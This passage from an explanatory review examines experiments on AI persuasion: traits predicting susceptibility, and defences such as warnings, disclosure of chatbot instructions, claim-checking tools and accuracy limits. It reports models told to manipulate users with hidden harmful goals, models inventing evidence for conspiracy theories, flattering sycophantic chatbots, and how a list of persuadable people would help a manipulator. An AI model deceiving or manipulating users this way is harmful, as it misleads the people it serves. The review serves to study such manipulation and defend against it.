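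People who rated their AI literacy higher were more likely to reject the budget after the assistant had argued against it (p = .008), even though they considered the assistant less competent. They may have thought they could pick out its good points without trusting it overall. A self-rating may also measure confidence more than understanding, since a person who recognises the vocabulary of AI may not know how a model can build a misleading argument. Yazan and colleagues cite research using objective tests, in which people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI.

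This finding needs replication because the study tested seven personal characteristics against two outcomes, and with 14 tests there is a fair chance that at least one would be significant by accident. The participants also had no way to tell who was right, since both the experts' assessment and the assistant's objections were invented opinions, so those who switched sides failed to resist persuasion but didn't necessarily make a mistake.

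### Personality

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Agreeable people are cooperative and tend to avoid conflict, so they seem the most likely to go along with a chatbot. In Talk2AI, agreeable and extraverted people reported more opinion change. In the flood-barrier study, none of the five traits predicted how much people's confidence in the experts fell, and people who were more agreeable were less likely to reject the budget (p = .032).

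People in the flood-barrier study heard from two sources that disagreed. Agreeable people may have wanted to go along with the experts, who spoke first and had more authority. In Talk2AI, participants heard only from the chatbot. Agreeableness could therefore make people cooperative without making them especially receptive to AI. If so, its effect would depend on who else had advised them.

The different outcome measures could also explain the disagreement. Talk2AI relied on self-reported change, which an agreeable person might exaggerate to be polite, while the flood-barrier study compared ratings from before and after the conversation. However, the flood-barrier study had only about half as many participants and no control group. Both studies used a ten-question personality test with only two questions per trait, which can easily miss a small effect.

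In Talk2AI, people who scored higher on openness to experience were more convinced of their original arguments after the conversations. This doesn't contradict the finding that conspiracy believers who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking changed their minds more, because the two traits are different.

A questionnaire designed to measure persuadability predicted persuasion slightly better than the Big Five did. When Jones and colleagues pooled their first three experiments, an adviser's chance of success rose by 3.9 percentage points with each standard deviation on the susceptibility scale. Most of this effect came from the part of the scale that measures need for cognition. Within single experiments, the scale's results were weak and inconsistent. A company or government that used it to find easily persuaded people would misidentify many.

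People may still differ in lasting ways that these questionnaires miss. In Talk2AI, adding a separate baseline for each participant raised the explained share of the variation in reported opinion change from about 17% to 55%. Some people therefore reported more change than others week after week, for reasons that the measured traits mostly don't capture. But each person kept the same topic and model throughout, so the differences could reflect how people felt about maths anxiety or climate change, or how they used the rating slider, instead of a general resistance to persuasion.

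### Age and education

There is even less evidence on age and education. Aldahoul and colleagues adjusted for both, which accounts for initial differences in opinion, but they did not test whether older or more educated people responded differently to the model. In Talk2AI, older people were more convinced of their arguments and found the chatbot more human, but age did not stand out as a predictor of reported opinion change. Coppock's experiments, which mostly used fixed messages, found little difference by age or education, and there is no good reason yet to expect chatbots to be very different.

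## Deciding where to put defences

Defences against persuasion by language models can target the people who are easiest to persuade, the situations in which almost anyone is easy to persuade, or the model and everyone who uses it. Targeting the most susceptible people requires traits that predict susceptibility well, but the traits studied so far predict it only modestly. Defences aimed at everyone have cut persuasion by half or more in several experiments. Only one of them, an instruction to use accurate claims, has been shown in a test to weaken misleading arguments more than accurate ones.

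### How much targeting would gain

In two political experiments by Orchinik and Rand (2026), reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, participants moved an average of 8.4 points toward the model's position on a 100-point scale. A short warning cut this shift roughly in half, so warning everyone would prevent about 4.2 points of movement per person. Warning a random quarter of people would achieve 25% of that benefit.

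Warning the most susceptible quarter would achieve more. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top quarter of people average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. If each standard deviation adds s points to how far a person moves, then

share of the full benefit = ¼ × (8.4 + 1.27 × s) / 8.4

| Points added per standard deviation of the trait | Average shift in the top quarter | Share of the full benefit |
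|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4 | 25% |
| 1 | 9.7 | 29% |
| 2 | 10.9 | 33% |
| 4 | 13.5 | 40% |

We can place real traits in this table by dividing each trait's effect by the average effect in the same experiment. In the DebunkBot data, each standard deviation of actively open-minded thinking added 3.7 points, or 23% of the average effect of 16 points. Since 23% of 8.4 points is about 1.9 points, warning the top quarter would bring 32% of the benefit of warning everyone.

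The result is similar for trust in AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) pooled four experiments in which a model argued for or against conspiracy theories, three with GPT-4o and one with newer models. They estimated each person's swing, which is the amount a model would raise the person's belief by promoting the theory plus the amount it would lower that belief by debunking the theory. The swing probably averaged about 28 points, and it was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust in AI. Warning only the most trusting quarter of people would therefore give about 31% of the benefit of warning everyone.

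Combining many characteristics helps a little more. A machine-learning analysis of the same data found an average swing of 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable. If the middle half averaged about halfway between, the top quarter accounted for about 35% of all the movement. But the analysis also took into account which theory people had discussed, so some of the apparent difference between people came from the topic. The swing was 38.7 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for the theory of a cover-up at the Area 51 military base.

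These figures assume perfect measurement of the trait. A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.6 would lower the 40% in the table to 37%, so a better questionnaire would not help much. The figures also assume that a warning removes the same proportion of everyone's movement. If it removed the same number of points from everyone instead, targeting would have no advantage.

A more serious problem is that the people who change their minds most are sometimes moving towards the truth. The open-minded believers who changed their minds most in the DebunkBot experiment were mostly giving up false beliefs, and people who trusted AI were persuaded more whether the model was promoting a theory or debunking it. A warning that made these people more resistant could keep them from accepting the corrections that would help them most.

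Targeting may still make sense for an expensive defence, such as a training course that an organisation can afford for only a quarter of its staff. A warning on a screen costs almost nothing to show to everyone.

### Warnings about what the model is trying to do

In Orchinik and Rand's first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The model argued against each participant's initial position, or in a random direction if the participant started near the middle. Before the conversation, a randomly chosen group read a paragraph explaining that language models can make mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

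Across both experiments, warnings reduced movement toward the model's position by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). Some participants in the second experiment were also told which side the model would take, but this made no clear difference. The warnings did not clearly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole (estimated fall of 0.8 points out of 100, with a confidence interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7).

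When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings prevented only 2.1 points of movement, about a quarter of the 8.4-point average. This estimate and the 48% reduction can both be right, because people moved much further on some topics than on others, and where they moved little, a reduction of a few points could be half of the shift. Some of the 8.4 points was probably regression to the mean, since the model usually argued against people's starting positions. Warnings couldn't prevent that part, so they may have removed more than 48% of the persuasion itself.

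The proportional reduction did not vary detectably between topics or between the two experiments. However, the second experiment had only about 27 people per condition on each topic, which weakens the evidence that the effect is uniform. Orchinik and Rand report no test of whether the warning worked better for people with particular traits.

A warning's content seems to matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning that AI systems can be biased barely affected persuasion, whereas a warning about partisan bias did make a difference. People may think of general bias as an accident that good arguments can outweigh, but become more careful when they learn that someone has told the model to change their minds.

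An experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, supports this explanation. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a GPT-5.6 model that argued for one of 60 policies. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent label stating that the chatbot was an AI. It rose by only 6.3 points among those who saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the side it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

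The plain label probably failed because, even without a label, 98% of people already knew they were talking to an AI. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same result for written messages about policy, in an experiment with 1,601 Americans. Yet the plain label is close to what Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but this rule doesn't require them to reveal what the AI is trying to achieve.

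People who read the instructions resisted by arguing back. In the chat, 15.5% of them openly disagreed with the model at least once, compared with 7.1% of people who saw no label. Those who read the instructions didn't leave sooner or become noticeably angrier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether people who initially opposed the policy reacted to the disclosure with more anger or counterarguing than others. They found no clear difference, and they did not report similar tests for lasting traits.

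The largest reduction came from warnings that continued throughout the conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked for advice from a model with a hidden, harmful goal, such as encouraging risky decisions in someone who had asked about managing money. After the model's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply, and they could click to see the phrase, the tactic and the goal behind it. These participants moved 3.3 points toward the model's goal, compared with 15.3 for people without the tags, a reduction of 78%.

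This system would be hard to use outside the laboratory because the tags came from the model's own plan. The researchers had told the model to choose a tactic before writing each reply, and a real manipulator is unlikely to reveal such a plan. When they asked another language model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human judges was close to chance (κ between 0.01 and 0.11). The two human judges agreed only moderately with each other (κ between 0.35 and 0.49).

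Warnings don't always reduce persuasion. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a sycophantic chatbot, which flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Labels that described this behaviour and its effects changed how people saw the chatbot but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. People may have little reason to argue with a chatbot that tells them what they hoped to hear, even if they know why it does so.

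### What a warning could cost

None of these experiments compared accurate with misleading arguments, so they can't show whether warnings improve discernment. Suppose, for example, that one conversation in 20 misleads the user and the other 19 inform them, each moves the user by 8.4 points, and a warning halves each shift. Over 20 conversations, the warning would prevent 4.2 points of movement toward falsehoods and about 80 points of movement toward the truth. It would do more harm than good unless the falsehoods were far more harmful than the truths were useful.

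Warnings may weaken good arguments less than others. When researchers told conspiracy believers beforehand that DebunkBot would try to change their minds, debunking worked about as well as before. Perhaps people who expect persuasion examine the evidence more closely and still find good evidence convincing. But this experiment differed from the political ones in its topics, participants and wording. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive a warning or not, and to talk to an accurate or a misleading model.

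Until someone runs that test, warnings make the most sense when someone has instructed the model to persuade. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to name their sponsors and explain how they use any personal data to choose recipients. Those rules don't currently cover chatbots. They also argue that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit, because otherwise they depend on the chatbot operator's honesty.

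### Identifying risky situations

Defences can also focus on moments when people are easy to mislead, whoever they are. People are surer of some beliefs than others, so a chatbot could ask users how sure they are before it answers, then suggest a second source to those who are unsure. This would not require any information about their personality.

Protecting less confident people first would bring a modest gain over choosing people at random. Jones and colleagues estimated that a misleading model would persuade 82% of people who were 50% confident in a right answer and 60% of those who were 90% confident. If its users were evenly split between these groups, protecting only the less confident half would bring 82/(82 + 60), or 58%, of the benefit of protecting everyone. Protecting the half with the lowest need for cognition would bring about 52%, and protecting a random half would bring 50%.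 Confidence is the better guide, although this comparison favours it by assuming two groups with very different levels of confidence.

Another feature of the situation is whether people soon find out the right answer. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often the language model talked participants in the fifth conversation out of a right answer they were very sure of.

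| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, people trusted an adviser that had always been wrong at least as much as one that had always been right. With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad adviser, but they also became more willing to follow the good adviser when it turned misleading. Averaged across both advisers, people were about as easy to mislead with feedback as without it (44% compared with 43%). Feedback helped people judge advisers but not arguments. This is useful as long as an adviser's past accuracy predicts its future accuracy, but a manipulator could give honest advice until people trusted it.

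Even clear feedback didn't fully protect people who were unsure. In the first experiment, a model that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants in the fifth conversation. Participants also struggled to tell whether a bad adviser was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead.

People often get this kind of feedback when they use a chatbot for tasks like writing a spreadsheet formula, which either works or doesn't. Feedback is slow or ambiguous for advice about diets and careers, and may never arrive for questions about history or politics. Jones and colleagues do not report whether feedback helped people with a high need for cognition more than others.

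A tool for checking claims could supply some of the missing feedback. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar asked 477 people to try an AI health assistant that made false claims. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some participants had to click a button to check the answer before continuing, some could choose to, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and some had no way to check.

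Trust in the assistant fell only among people who clicked a button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so, but they may have been more suspicious to begin with. The results from the required check are therefore better evidence that checking itself makes a difference.

In principle, checking a claim improves discernment more than a general warning does, because the result of a check depends on whether the claim is true. This experiment couldn't show that, since the assistant always gave false information. A fair test would include accurate answers and measure whether checking made people trust those answers more. It should also record who uses an optional checking button. If people who enjoy hard thinking click it most often, the tool will help least the people who are least likely to examine a claim on their own.

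### Putting limits on the model

The best evidence of improved discernment comes from changing the model's instructions. Costello and colleagues used the ordinary version of GPT-4o in their second and third experiments on conspiracy theories. They allowed it to invent evidence in the second experiment and required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the third.

| Instruction to the model | Rise in belief when promoting the theory | Fall in belief when debunking it | Difference |
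|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
| Must be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |

The accuracy instruction cut persuasion toward conspiracy theories by about 60%, while debunking remained roughly as effective. The share of false claims in the model's arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, so people were probably less persuaded because the model made fewer bad arguments, not because they got better at spotting them.

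Part of the improvement came from the model not following instructions. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't really do so, often because the accurate facts led it to argue against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still only 64% as persuasive as the version that could invent evidence.

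The two experiments recruited their participants separately, and the average age was 59 in the second and 48 in the third, so the difference between their results could have other causes. But each participant in the third experiment was randomly assigned to hear arguments for or against their theory, so the greater success of debunking there is solid evidence. Costello and colleagues do not report whether the accuracy instruction helped people with some traits more than others.

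Instructing a model to be accurate does little to stop it from misleading people with true facts. In the third experiment, when the model promoted conspiracy theories, belief in them still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Developers would also have to require models to select evidence fairly, which is harder to check than whether individual claims are accurate.

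Whoever writes a chatbot's instructions can also leave out the one about accuracy. A reliable limit therefore has to be part of the model itself. The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, shows that this is possible. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 to promote a conspiracy theory and let it invent evidence, it complied in only 21% of conversations, and belief fell by 14.0 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied with the same instructions, and belief rose by 16 to 23 points. Developers have since released newer models, but a manipulator can still choose whichever model is most willing to help. Limits on one company's model protect only that company's users unless other companies adopt them too.

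### Who else could use a list of persuadable people

A list of susceptible people would be at least as useful to a manipulator as to someone trying to protect them. If each standard deviation of a trait added 4 points to persuasion, a campaign that could reach only a quarter of the public would get 40% of the effect of reaching everyone by using the list, compared with 25% by choosing people at random. The manipulator also needs the list more, because a company can warn all of its users at almost no cost, while a campaign has to compete for people's attention. Simon argues that getting attention is the harder part of persuasion outside the laboratory.

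Making such a list also intrudes on people's privacy. A company would have to give its users a personality questionnaire or infer their traits from their conversations, and people may not expect a question about their health or marriage to count toward a gullibility score. If the company kept the scores, it could sell them, lose them in a data breach or use them in its own advertising. A less intrusive option would be to let people test themselves without sending the result to anyone, then turn on stronger warnings if they wanted them.

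Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. These grounds don't include need for cognition, open-mindedness, trust in AI or uncertainty about a subject. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

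The vulnerabilities covered by the law therefore have little in common with the traits that have predicted persuasion in experiments. In the pooled analysis by Costello and colleagues, age did not reliably predict how much people's views changed, while trust in AI was among the strongest predictors. These results don't show that the law protects the wrong people, because it is meant to prevent serious harm, and the experiments included no children and were not designed to study people with dementia or severe financial problems.

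Article 5 also bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. This ban applies whatever a person's traits, so a company that used a chatbot to find people who dislike hard thinking and trick them into ruinous investments could break the law, even though that trait is not a listed vulnerability. If the company instead gave the same people accurate but one-sided arguments for a political party, neither ban would clearly apply.
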